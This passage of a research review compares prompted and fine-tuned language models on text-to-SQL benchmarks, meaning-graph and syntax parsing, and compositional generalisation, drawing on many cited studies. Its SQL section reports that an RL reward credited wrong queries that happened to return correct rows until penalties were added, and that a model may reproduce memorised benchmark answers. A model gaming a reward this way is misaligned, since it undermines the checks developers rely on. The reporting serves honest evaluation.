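Training added less than three percentage points to the prompted model with tools, or about three if we use the 71.2% that Kakkar and colleagues report for it elsewhere in the paper. That is a small gain for labelling 6,601 questions and training on eight high-end graphics processors, though it might be worth having in a product that answers thousands of questions a day.

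In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own solutions and learns from how well they do. For each question, Gemma made 16 attempts, and a program scored them mainly on whether the final query returned the right rows. If attempt *i* has reward *R*ᵢ, and the 16 rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the training signal for that attempt is roughly

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

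Suppose a correct query earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward μ is then 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a normalized reward of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

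Kakkar and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to get around this. For questions that Gemma had failed 16 times, they showed it the reference query and had it write out reasoning that led to a correct answer. Training on these solutions and Gemma's own correct ones raised the share of development questions that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 76.9% to 81.3%. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed that share (77.2%) but did more for first-attempt accuracy. It mostly taught the model to use its tools. Without them, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 70.1%, hardly better than the original.

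Training may need far fewer examples than OmniSQL's 2.5 million. In *LIMIT*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 796 examples and reached 66.9%, or 69.1% with voting. But they selected those examples from a pool of 24,457 synthetic ones, apparently written for the same databases as the test questions, and made sure the selection covered every table. A company with one important database could do the same, but the result doesn't show how well the model would handle a database it hadn't trained on.

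### A small trained model against a prompted agent

Memon and colleagues built LuthorSQL to answer routine questions quickly on a company's own hardware. It adds two small trained components to OmniSQL-7B. The first chooses columns, filters and calculations from fixed lists in a single pass, and ordinary code converts these choices into SQL. The system runs up to 32 candidate queries, and the second component picks the best. LuthorSQL takes 0.84 seconds per question on one graphics processor and scores 68.0% on BIRD's hidden test.

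The comparison model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running as an agent that could inspect the database and was told to run at most eight queries before answering.

| Questions | LuthorSQL | Opus agent |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD development set (1,534) | 59.4% | 84.0% |
| Held-out BIRD training databases (348) | 63.2% | 80.2% |
| KaggleDBQA and Spider-Realistic (693) | 70.3% | 88.3% |
| Newly built databases (227) | 63.9% | 97.4% |

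The prompted agent led by at least 17 points on every set it was run on. Memon and colleagues didn't run it on the hidden test, so there is no prompted score to compare with LuthorSQL's 68.0%. They also can't explain why LuthorSQL scored nearly nine points higher on the hidden test than on the development set.

LuthorSQL is also not the strongest trained model. Its form can't express about 15% of the development set's reference queries, and OmniSQL-7B scores three points higher by writing SQL directly. Kakkar and colleagues' trained Gemma is a better comparison, and the agent leads it by nine or ten points on the development set. Opus is a more capable model than Gemma, so even that gap doesn't show that prompting is the better method.

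The agent's prompt contained instructions, the question and the hint but no demonstrations, so it isn't an example of few-shot prompting either. The agent could call up the table definitions, column descriptions and three sample rows per table. It could also check how the database stores a date or spells a name, which a demonstration from another database couldn't have shown it. The result is good evidence that a very capable model can write SQL without labelled examples, but we can't tell from it how much demonstrations would add.

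For 10,000 questions a day, the agent costs about $200, or 2 cents per question, while LuthorSQL would cost about $6 on a rented graphics processor. Memon and colleagues therefore tried a combined system in which LuthorSQL answers when its top-scoring result is well ahead of the runner-up and otherwise passes the question to Opus. On the new databases, LuthorSQL answered nearly half of the questions itself and got 96% of those right. When the rest went to Opus directly through Anthropic's programming interface, the combined system scored 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for Opus alone, and cost a third less. The saving was smaller than the share of questions LuthorSQL answered because Opus received the harder ones.

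### Answers the model has already seen

BIRD's development questions and their reference queries have been public since 2023, so they may have been in a model's pretraining data. Memon and colleagues tested Opus for this by giving it only the question and the name of the database, with no schema and no tools. A model that hadn't memorized the schema would have to guess the table and column names.

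| Questions | Right result, no schema | Reference query reproduced | Right result, with database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Realistic | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| KaggleDBQA | 79.5% | 53.0% | 76.2% |
| Held-out BIRD training databases | 79.3% | 48.3% | 80.2% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 86.2% | 58.4% | – |

The middle column counts queries identical to the reference apart from spacing, capitals and quotation marks. On the first two sets, Opus did slightly better without seeing the database than with it. Memon and colleagues took 100 questions from Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset of the development set, and gave Opus the first half of each, along with the name of the dataset. Opus completed 91 of them word for word. Memorization alone could therefore explain nearly all of the agent's accuracy on these public sets.

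But the agent did about as well when memory could help it less. Memon and colleagues had another model rename every table and column and reword the questions. Opus then scored 72.9% on the questions that LuthorSQL had passed on, compared with 72.3% before. It could still have remembered the structure of a query.

The new databases are stronger evidence because they contain data from July 2026 or later, after Opus's training ended. They cover subjects such as earthquakes, product recalls and Formula 1 races. Opus scored 97.4% on them, but this is probably an overestimate, because the questions often name the columns they need and language models did most of the checking. The researchers also removed 13 questions with disputed answers, and counting those as failures would lower the score to 92.1%. LuthorSQL still scored far lower, at 63.9%, on the same 227 questions, so the agent's lead doesn't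 depend on Opus having seen the answers in training.

Trained models can also benefit from earlier exposure to evaluation data. OmniSQL's training data includes all of BIRD's training questions, among them the 348 that Memon and colleagues held out from LuthorSQL's training. The pretrained models that developers start from may also have seen the development set.

### Wrong reference answers

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) had SQL experts review BIRD Mini-Dev with help from an AI agent. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples, compared with 32.3% in an earlier audit. In one example, the question is which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the hint gives this range as "K-12", so the reference query also counts kindergarten pupils. A system that answers the question as written can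 therefore be marked wrong.

These errors change which system ranks first. Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 development questions and re-tested 16 open-source systems. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved nine places. CHESS, which divides the work among several prompted agents, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The sample is too small to rank closely matched systems reliably, but a 19-point change is hard to dismiss.

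Wrong reference answers can also favour a model that has memorised them. BIRD's maintainers revised the development set in 2025, changing the reference result for 83 of the questions Memon and colleagues examined. With LuthorSQL's candidate answers in its prompt, Opus matched the old result on 39 of these questions and the new one on 26. LuthorSQL matched the old result on 15 and the new one on 24. This is consistent with Opus sometimes recalling published mistakes, but the counts are too small to be conclusive.

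Errors in training data do more direct damage, because reinforcement learning rewards wrong answers when the reference query is wrong. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), SQL experts checked about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples in two to four rounds and found a wrong reference query in 52.1% of them. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, reports that training on the corrected examples instead of the originals improved results by 8 to 14 points with the same training method.

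The team trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, on the corrected examples and tested it on a corrected version of Mini-Dev. It scored 88.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, prompted without task training, scored in the mid-80s. However, the reward gave full marks to wrong queries that happened to return the right answer. If each of Lucas Wyldbore's orders contains a single book, for example, averaging item prices gives the same answer as averaging order totals. In a trial run, 32.8% of the rewarded queries weren't fully equivalent to the reference. The team then penalised queries that a solver could prove different from the reference, and penalised the model for skipping a required check against the hint. Accuracy rose to 91.4%, and to 93.0% with a vote over 16 samples.

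The trained model's score equals the 92.96% that data engineers and database students scored on BIRD, but the human score comes from the original questions, not the corrected ones. With only about 500 test questions, the model's score has a margin of error of about two points. Its lead over the prompted models is more certain, although task-specific training isn't the only difference between them. Thinking Machines, which published these results, sells the training service that the team used.

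The trained model costs 3.5 cents per question, or 56 cents with 16 samples. Thinking Machines says it costs 12–15% as much as the two prompted models. If this refers to the 16-sample version, the prompted models cost roughly $4 per question. Prompting can be much cheaper, since Memon and colleagues ran their Opus agent for 2 cents per question.

### Company databases and unclear questions

BIRD's databases are small by company standards. Five of the 11 in the development set have at most six tables, which may be why Beskorovainyi gained nothing by removing irrelevant tables. Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark built to resemble company data, averages 812 columns per database, and its reference queries average 162 words and symbols. A system has to find a few relevant columns among hundreds before it can write a query.

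Jin and colleagues also found errors in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public answers. In one, the annotators had swapped latitude and longitude, so the reference query searched for weather records in the wrong part of the world. With error rates this high, a difference of a few points between a prompted and a trained system is weak evidence of which is better. Clean training data still had a large effect on this benchmark. Thinking Machines reports that a Qwen3 model trained on the corrected BIRD examples did 14% better than the same model trained on the original ones, although neither had trained on databases of the kind in Spider 2.0-Snow.

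Real users also ask vague questions and change their minds. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) tested models on tasks that require a dialogue with the user. GPT-5, a 2025 model, completed 8.7% of the tasks when the conversation followed a set pattern and 17.0% when the model could decide when to ask a question or explore the database. Newer models will probably do better, but these tasks depend on finding out what the user wants. Labelled pairs of questions and queries don't give prompted or trained models much practice at that.

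## Can prompted models produce the meaning graphs and syntax trees that linguists annotate?

Unlike SQL, linguists' meaning graphs and syntax trees are rare in pretraining text and can't be executed to check for mistakes. In published tests, prompted models have produced them much less accurately than trained parsers, with a Smatch score of 0.60 against about 0.85 on meaning graphs, and 73% against 88% on English syntax trees. But most of these tests used models that are now old or were never among the strongest, and a good part of the gap comes from models failing to follow annotation conventions rather than misunderstanding the sentence.

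### A graph for one sentence

The graphs of Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which Smatch compares, are usually written with nested brackets. "The teacher didn't sing" becomes:

```
(s / sing-01
   :polarity -
   :ARG0 (p / person
            :ARG0-of (t / teach-01)))
```

The graph contains a singing event, which `:polarity -` negates. The singer (`ARG0`) is a person who teaches. As with the flight queries in ATIS, a model has to know the notation's conventions as well as understand the sentence. AMR's guidelines split "teacher" into a person and an act of teaching. The number in `sing-01` refers to one sense of the verb in PropBank, a fixed inventory that also defines what `ARG0` and `ARG1` mean for each sense. AMR also has nearly 100 general relations, such as time and manner, and about 80 types of named entity (Mansouri, 2025, *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation*).

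Two sentences with the same meaning can have different graphs, as in Mansouri's example of "He was absent" and "He was not present". A parser that writes the second graph for the first sentence scores lower, and the graphs can't be executed to show that they are equivalent. Models have also had little AMR to learn from. AMR 3.0, the largest standard collection, has 59,255 sentences, a tiny amount compared with the code on the web.

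### Well-formed graphs with the wrong meaning

Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for the graphs of 30 sentences. Ten came from AMR 3.0, ten from *The Little Prince*, and ten from websites published in 2023, too recently for the models to have seen them in pretraining. The prompt contained either no demonstrations or five that resembled the sentence. The researchers marked the graphs by hand. These are the results with five demonstrations, rounded to the nearest 10%:

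| Share of graphs with | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic form of an AMR graph | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The right main event | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| All participants in the events | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| All modifiers of the events | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| All modifiers of the participants | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| An acceptable analysis overall | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Without demonstrations, the models found the main event 40% of the time and never produced an acceptable graph. Demonstrations corrected the format and helped the models find the main event, but even GPT-4 got only about three of the 30 graphs right.

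The marking was lenient. It ignored PropBank sense numbers, accepted synonyms, and didn't penalise a model for writing `ARG1` instead of `ARG0`. A graph could also differ from the reference and still be marked acceptable, so the low scores can't come just from failing to match one annotator's choices.

The 100% for basic form was lenient too, because the Smatch program couldn't read many of the graphs. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced the unreadable ones with a placeholder, GPT-4 scored 0.26 on the 2023 sentences. After they repaired the format by hand, it scored 0.47. AMRBart, a trained parser, scored 0.79 on the same sentences. The reference graphs there were corrected output from another trained parser, which may have favoured AMRBart, but AMRBart also scored higher on the AMR 3.0 sentences, with 0.78 to GPT-4's 0.51.

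### Five demonstrations against 55,000 training sentences

Two larger studies from 2025 allow a rough comparison of prompting and training on AMR 3.0. *GPT makes a poor AMR parser* (Li and Fowlie, 2025) prompted GPT-4o with five demonstrations. *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (Ho, 2025) fine-tuned four small open models with LoRA on consumer graphics cards.

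| System | Method | Smatch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prompted | 0.60 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) | fine-tuned | 0.779 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama (8 billion) | fine-tuned | 0.783 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | fine-tuned | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | fine-tuned | 0.804 |
| LeakDistill | specialised parser | 0.846 |
| Best parser in Ho's comparison | specialised parser | 0.854 |

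The prompted and fine-tuned models may not have parsed the same sentences. Ho reports testing on 1,722 sentences, but the paper lists 1,722 sentences in the development set and 1,898 in the test set. Using different sentences is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points, but it could easily explain the smaller gaps in the table.

The comparison also provides little evidence about prompting as a method. GPT-4o received five examples at a time, while AMR 3.0 has 55,635 training sentences. Neither Li and Fowlie nor Ettinger and colleagues tried the hundreds of demonstrations that helped so much with named entities. None of these studies tested both prompting and training on the same model.

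The prompted scores are also old. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o appears to be the newest model with a published score for writing whole AMR graphs from a prompt. In November 2026, *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026) still gave 0.60 as the score for a prompted GPT model. Scores had been rising quickly before then. GPT-3.5 reached only 0.50 with five demonstrations on AMR 2.0, whose test sentences make up most of the AMR 3.0 test set. Current models may do far better than GPT-4o, but nobody seems to have tested them on this task.

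### Syntax trees

Researchers have tested somewhat newer models on syntax. A dependency tree attaches each word to another word, called its head, and labels the relation. In "The teacher sang", "The" attaches to "teacher" as its determiner, and "teacher" attaches to "sang" as its subject. The labelled attachment score is the share of words with the right head and label.

In early 2025, most open models were hopeless at this without demonstrations. *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* compared them with baselines that never saw the sentence, such as random trees, and *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* (2025) reports that most of the models failed to beat the best of these. Larger models did much better in an October 2026 test by Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, on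 2,077 sentences of English web text:

| Prompt | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| The same three for every sentence | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Three with similar meaning | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Three with similar grammar | 72.4% | 73.2% |

Stanza, a trained parser, scored 88.0% on the same sentences. The retriever looked for demonstrations with similar grammar by comparing sentence lengths and part-of-speech sequences, so "The cat slept" would match "A bus arrived" despite the different topic. At least 99.7% of outputs were in the required format in every condition, so a format constraint would have helped very little. Neither model was close to the strongest available in October 2026, and gpt-oss ran with its reasoning turned off.

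A constituency tree instead groups words into nested phrases. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 with five demonstrations. On the Penn Treebank, a standard English collection, GPT-4 scored 73.4 F1 over the phrases, while the trained Berkeley parser scored 95.8. On Chinese, the scores were 44.7 and 90.7.

Prompting has come closer to matching trained parsers in some languages with few annotated sentences. In *LLM Dependency Parsing with In-Context Rules*, Ginn and Palmer (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight such languages, giving it five demonstrations and a list of the relations that each word had in the training data. Gemini came within about a point of the best trained parser in Erzya and K'iche' and slightly beat it in Komi Zyrian, but trailed by 7 to 22 points in the other five. The gap can be large even when training data is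 scarce. In Yoruba, the trained parser learned from only 182 sentences and still led by 21 points.

### Misunderstood sentences or unknown conventions?

Part of the gap between prompted and trained parsers comes from labelling errors. In Afridi and colleagues' best condition, Qwen2.5-72B found the right head for 82.1% of words, compared with Stanza's 90.7%. Of the words with correct heads, Qwen labelled 89% correctly and Stanza 97%. If Qwen had labelled as accurately as Stanza, it would have got both head and label right for about 80% of words, and the gap would have been eight points instead of 15.

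Labels depend heavily on the annotation scheme, and they are harder than heads for people too. In *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers of Kinyarwanda annotated the same sentences and agreed on the head for 82% of words, but on both head and label for only 76%. Even the choice of head can depend on convention. In "Maria is a teacher", the scheme used for the English test attaches "is" to "teacher", while other grammars attach "teacher" to "is".

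The detailed AMR results also suggest that GPT-4o has trouble with annotation conventions. It scored 14 out of 100 on words like "teacher" that expand into several nodes, and 4 on imperatives, while AMRBart scored 84 and 66. Li and Fowlie classed both categories as specific to AMR. Across all such categories, GPT-4o averaged 25, about half its overall average, whereas AMRBart did almost as well on them as on everything else. On labels and other items that occurred in the AMR training data, AMRBart scored 93 and GPT-4o 71, but on items that didn't, they scored 58 and 57. Much of the trained parser's advantage therefore came from having been trained on the items being tested.

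Giving the model the annotators' guidelines has so far helped little, though it ought to help if missing conventions are the problem. Ginn and Palmer found that guidelines gave GPT-4o small gains with zero or three demonstrations and none with five. Li and Fowlie found no significant gain from AMR guidelines, but they tested them only with GPT-3.5.

An experiment on Latin suggests that examples convey conventions better than written rules do. In *THIVLVC*, Pommeret, Wagret and Deret (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash revise the output of UDPipe, a trained parser, with the official guidelines in the prompt. The table gives labelled attachment scores.

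| System | Poetry (Seneca) | Prose (Aquinas) |
|---|---|---|
| UDPipe alone | 57.2% | 82.2% |
| Revised with guidelines | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Revised with guidelines and five similar examples | 72.9% | 83.3% |

Without any examples, Gemini improved UDPipe's weak parses of Latin poetry by 13 points, which shows that it could analyse Latin syntax. It made UDPipe's good parses of prose worse unless it was given examples. Most of this loss came from fine distinctions between labels. When Pommeret and colleagues ignored label subtypes, the loss shrank from 6.5 points to 2.4.

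Some of the remaining errors counted against Gemini were mistakes in the reference. Two annotators compared the answers in 300 places where the full system disagreed with the reference, without knowing which answer was which. Both preferred the system's answer in 89 cases and the reference's in 78. The reference also labelled the same construction, *pertinere ad* ("to concern"), in two different ways.

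Conventions don't explain all of GPT-4's errors, however. Zhang, Hou and colleagues had a program flag every phrase in GPT-4's trees whose structure never occurred in the training treebank, then show the model similar structures that did occur there. This raised its score from 73.4 to 83.5, which closed less than half of the gap to the Berkeley parser.

Ettinger and colleagues tested directly whether the models misunderstood sentences by asking them to describe each one's events, participants and modifiers in plain English. GPT-4's descriptions identified all the participants in 60% of cases and all the event modifiers in 40%, compared with 50% for each in its graphs. These differences are too small to be meaningful in a sample of 30 sentences. GPT-4 wrongly split "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows" into two events in both formats. The researchers conclude that the models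 probably struggle with more than AMR's notation.

That is a fair reading of this example, but the English prompt still relied on some of AMR's distinctions. GPT-4 had to identify the "primary event" of a sentence that began "There was no issue as we boarded the train". It chose the boarding, as many readers would, and lost marks because the main point in the reference is the absence of an issue.

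Models can also fail to apply an analysis they are capable of. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4 judged parses of 20 sentences with an ambiguous phrase, such as "John saw the man with a telescope". It was right half the time when asked for a general critique and 95% of the time when told which phrase to check. In *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?* (2026), 34% of GPT-5.4's attempts to write a formal grammar from a sentence alone were rated "Bad", compared with 8% when the prompt supplied a formal analysis of the sentence's structure. That analysis gives the model both the sentence's structure and the scheme to follow, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

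A trained parser can supply the annotation conventions while a prompted model checks the meaning. Yuen and colleagues turned AMRBart's graphs back into sentences, then had GPT-4o compare these with the originals and repair the graphs where the meaning differed. In one case, AMRBart's graph showed the teacher leaving instead of the student, and GPT-4o corrected the link. The best version raised AMRBart's Smatch score from 0.800 to 0.822 on a set of deliberately difficult sentences, but only from 0.842 to 0.845 on AMR 3.0. GPT-5.2 did worse in the same role because it made unnecessary changes. This is weak evidence about GPT-5.2's grasp of AMR, since the prompt worked best with GPT-4o and didn't transfer well to other models.

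## Can prompted models handle new combinations of familiar parts?

AMRBart's large lead over GPT-4o on meaning graphs vanished on items that weren't in its training data. Something similar can happen with requests that test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle familiar parts in combinations that no labelled example contains. In a large comparison from 2022, a prompted model with 540 billion parameters did worse than a fine-tuned one with 60 million on 14 of 15 tests. This is somewhat surprising, because trained models tend to repeat patterns from their training data, which might give prompting an advantage. A few months later, a more elaborate prompting method beat the best trained system on one of the same datasets, though the dataset was artificial and the method required a lot of manual work.

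### Four ways to hold out combinations

Someone who understands "she", "loves" and "the dog" can understand "she loves the dog" the first time they hear it. To test a model for this ability, researchers split a dataset so that the test set contains familiar elements in new combinations. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the conditions formally. If *P* is the set of basic elements, *R* the set of rules for combining them and *C* the set of combinations, then

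$$P_{\text{test}} \subseteq P_{\text{train}}, \qquad R_{\text{test}} \subseteq R_{\text{train}}, \qquad C_{\text{train}} \cap C_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$$

A random split usually violates the last condition. "Which states border Texas?" may be in the training set and "Which states border Ohio?" in the test set, and a model can answer the second by changing one word in its answer to the first. A template split prevents this by replacing names with placeholders and putting all examples with the same output template in the same set. A length split trains on short outputs and tests on long ones.

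A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split keeps individual elements about equally common in the training and test sets but makes their combinations as different as possible. In questions about films, for instance, "directed" might appear mostly with "edited" in training and with "produced" in testing.

The fourth kind of split holds out combinations of two domains. SMCalFlow-CS has about 21,000 training requests that concern either the calendar or the company's organisation chart, plus 8, 16 or 32 that involve both. The main test consists only of requests that involve both. One such request is "schedule a meeting with my team", whose program would be:

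```
(Yield (CreateCommitEventWrapper (CreatePreflightEventWrapper
    (Event.attendees_? (AttendeeListHasPeople
        (FindTeamOf (toRecipient (CurrentUser))))))))
```

A calendar request such as "Schedule a meeting with Alex" shows how to use `Event.attendees_?`, and a question about who is on the user's team shows how to use `FindTeamOf`. To schedule a meeting with the user's team, the parser has to put `FindTeamOf` inside `Event.attendees_?` and link them with `AttendeeListHasPeople`, because a team has several members. A meeting with the user's manager needs `AttendeeListHasRecipient` instead. The parser may not learn that distinction from calendar requests alone, which makes the few examples that combine both kinds of request especially valuable.

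### Model size and three kinds of adaptation

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, asked whether larger models would solve this problem. They used five sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion. They fine-tuned every T5 and the two smaller PaLMs, applied prompt tuning to T5, and prompted all three PaLMs. Each prompt contained as many retrieved demonstrations as fitted into 1,920 tokens, about 12 to 15 for the longest outputs and more than 50 for the shortest.

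Besides SMCalFlow-CS and the geography questions of GeoQuery, they used two datasets whose sentences come from a grammar. CFQ has questions, mostly about films, with queries in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs of facts. COGS, which Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, introduced, has sentences such as "Camila gave a cake in a storage to Emma". In the notation that Qiu and colleagues used, its answer is:

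```
give(agent = Camila, theme = cake(nmod.in = storage), recipient = Emma)
```

The table gives exact match in per cent, averaged where a dataset has three splits of the same kind.

| Test | T5 60M, fine-tuned | T5 11B, fine-tuned | PaLM 62B, fine-tuned | PaLM 62B, prompted | PaLM 540B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 88.7 | 89.8 | 93.6 | 44.8 | 58.8 |
| CFQ, MCD | 27.8 | 36.7 | 53.4 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
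| GeoQuery, template | 82.5 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| GeoQuery, MCD | 68.3 | 67.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| GeoQuery, length | 40.3 | 38.5 | 44.2 | 40.6 | 57.9 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 8 mixed examples | 15.8 | 11.4 | 26.9 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 16 mixed examples | 37.8 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 32 mixed examples | 58.6 | 59.2 | 51.1 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, length | 50.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 8.1 | 13.9 |

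Fine-tuning a much larger T5 made little difference on most tests, with CFQ the main exception, and sometimes lowered the score. Prompting improved with model size on all 15 splits, but PaLM 540B still scored below the smallest T5, which is 9,000 times smaller, on every split except GeoQuery's length split.

The two PaLM 62B columns give the best comparison of the methods, because both methods used the same model and the same pool of labelled examples. Fine-tuning scored higher on all 15 splits, by 49 points on both COGS and CFQ but by less than four on the GeoQuery length split. Longer prompts could have held more of the pool, but they might not have closed the gap, because PaLM 540B's scores on most splits stopped rising before its prompts were full.

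Qiu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the SMCalFlow-CS tests have only 360 requests, so a difference of five points there could be noise. Results can also differ between training runs, as in COGS, where Kim and Linzen's scores on new combinations varied by 6 to 8 points with the random seed. The main result still holds because many of the gaps are far larger.

The results for mixed examples may be the most useful to developers. Increasing the number of these examples from 8 to 32 raised the smallest T5's score from 15.8% to 58.6%. Developers who can guess which skills users will combine should label a few dozen such requests before looking for a larger model.

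Prompt tuning, which trains only a short series of input vectors, did best on GeoQuery. With T5 11B it averaged 87.7% on the template splits and 81.2% on the MCD splits, 5 and 14 points above full fine-tuning. It did much worse on SMCalFlow-CS, where it scored 23.6% with 32 mixed examples and zero with eight.

### Copied patterns and missing functions

Given the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest T5 correctly used `FindTeamOf`. T5 11B wrote `(Event.subject_? (?= "Team Meeting"))`, which creates an event with that title without inviting anyone. Larger fine-tuned models made this kind of mistake more often, using functions from one domain and treating the rest of the request as text. On GeoQuery, they also more often copied whole programs from the training set, which is always wrong on these splits. Qiu and colleagues saw neither trend with prompting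 or prompt tuning.

Fine-tuned models also tended to output common fragments instead of rare ones. For the question "what river flows through m0", where `m0` stands for a place name, T5 11B used the function `loc_2` ("located in") instead of `traverse_2`. The sequence `river, loc_2` occurs 51 times in the training outputs and `river, traverse_2` only four times. In 72% of this model's errors on that split, the sequence it produced was more common in training than the correct one.

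On length splits, every method produced outputs that were too short. On GeoQuery, larger fine-tuned T5 models produced even shorter outputs, while larger prompted PaLM models produced longer ones. That may be why prompting did best on GeoQuery's length split.

Larger models usually produced fewer programs with unbalanced brackets, but many remained, especially on SMCalFlow-CS. Qiu and colleagues didn't constrain the output with a grammar, which would have prevented these errors. A grammar might have helped the prompted models more than the fine-tuned ones, since constraints had helped GPT-3 more than BART on Overnight.

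Some of prompting's errors were unrelated to new combinations. COGS uses a different notation for each of "a boy", "the boy" and "James", and PaLM kept confusing them even with many examples of each in the prompt. Without these errors, it would have scored 29 points higher, close to 88% and about the same as the smallest T5. Most of the gap on COGS therefore reflects notation that PaLM didn't pick up from its demonstrations.

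### Demonstrations chosen with the answer in hand

The training examples most similar to a mixed request often lack a function that the request needs, as with the request to meet Jim's manager. When Qiu and colleagues retrieved demonstrations by shared words, the prompt contained every symbol of the correct program for only 58% of mixed requests.

PaLM 540B scored much higher with an oracle retriever, which sees the correct output and picks the training examples whose programs share the most pieces with it. No real system could use this retriever, but it shows how the model does when retrieval is very good. With 8 mixed examples, the score rose from 4.7% to 33.9%, which beats every fine-tuned model. With 32, it rose from 11.7% to 45.6%, which is still 13 points below the smallest T5.

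The oracle's prompts contained all the necessary symbols for nearly every development request, but PaLM got only 44% of those mixed requests right, compared with 87% of single-domain requests under the same condition. Better retrieval can therefore solve part of the problem, but PaLM often failed to combine the symbols even when they were all in the prompt.

Qiu and colleagues describe the oracle as an approximate upper bound, but ordinary retrieval sometimes scores higher. On one GeoQuery template split, PaLM scored 68.0% with the oracle and 81.6% with ordinary retrieval. Choosing each demonstration for its overlap with the answer can also produce a redundant set. Levy and colleagues address this redundancy with covering sets, which improved results on three datasets of new combinations and also helped when they combined demonstrations with fine-tuning.

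### Solving a sentence in steps

Qiu and colleagues had PaLM write the whole program at once. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues instead had Codex build up the program from simpler sentences. They built on least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues had tried on SCAN, a set of artificial commands with a vocabulary of about 20 words. To translate "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first translates "look right", then "look around right", and so on, with each answer added to the prompt. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), Codex scored 16.7% on SCAN with a standard prompt and 99.7% with newer prompting methods.

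CFQ is harder because its phrases don't have fixed translations. In one question "a art director" (the dataset's wording) becomes `?x1 a art_director`, while in another it becomes `?x0 art_directed M0`. The dataset also has more than 50 types and relations, too many to show in one short list of examples. Drozdov and colleagues therefore used three steps.

First, a series of prompts has Codex find the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases of the sentence, which gives a syntax tree. Second, a program uses the tree to choose demonstrations. It reduces "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed" to the pattern "What V N that M and M V", looks for examples that match large parts of it, and then checks that some example covers each individual phrase. A CFQ question gets between 4 and 35 demonstrations this way. Third, Codex translates a series of increasingly complex sentences.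 For this question, the series could be:

```
What was produced by an art director
  => ?x0 produced_by ?x1 . ?x1 a art_director
What was produced by an art director that M1 employed
  => ?x0 produced_by ?x1 . ?x1 a art_director . M1 employed ?x1
What was produced by an art director that M1 and M2 employed
  => ?x0 produced_by ?x1 . ?x1 a art_director . M1 employed ?x1 . M2 employed ?x1
```

Every line is a complete sentence, so Codex always has the context it needs to translate "art director".

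The method averaged 95.0% on the three MCD splits of CFQ, compared with 90.9% for the best trained system, a specialised parser. On COGS it scored 99.2%, just below the 99.5% of a T5 trained on additional synthetic examples. The labelled pool for CFQ was 1,000 randomly chosen training examples, about 1% of the total. For COGS, the researchers picked 89 examples (0.4%) by hand and added 28 that appeared in every prompt.

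These shares don't count the work of writing worked examples for each parsing prompt and matching rules for each dataset. CFQ and COGS sentences also come from grammars, which makes them easier to break into parts than what a real user might type. Drozdov and colleagues didn't test GeoQuery or SMCalFlow-CS, where people wrote the requests.

Decomposition also explains only a small part of the 84-point improvement over PaLM, which had scored 10.5% on the first MCD split. On a sample of 500 questions from that split, Codex scored 80.8% with plain demonstrations, 87.2% when it wrote out intermediate steps before its answer, and 94.4% with the full method, including decomposition.

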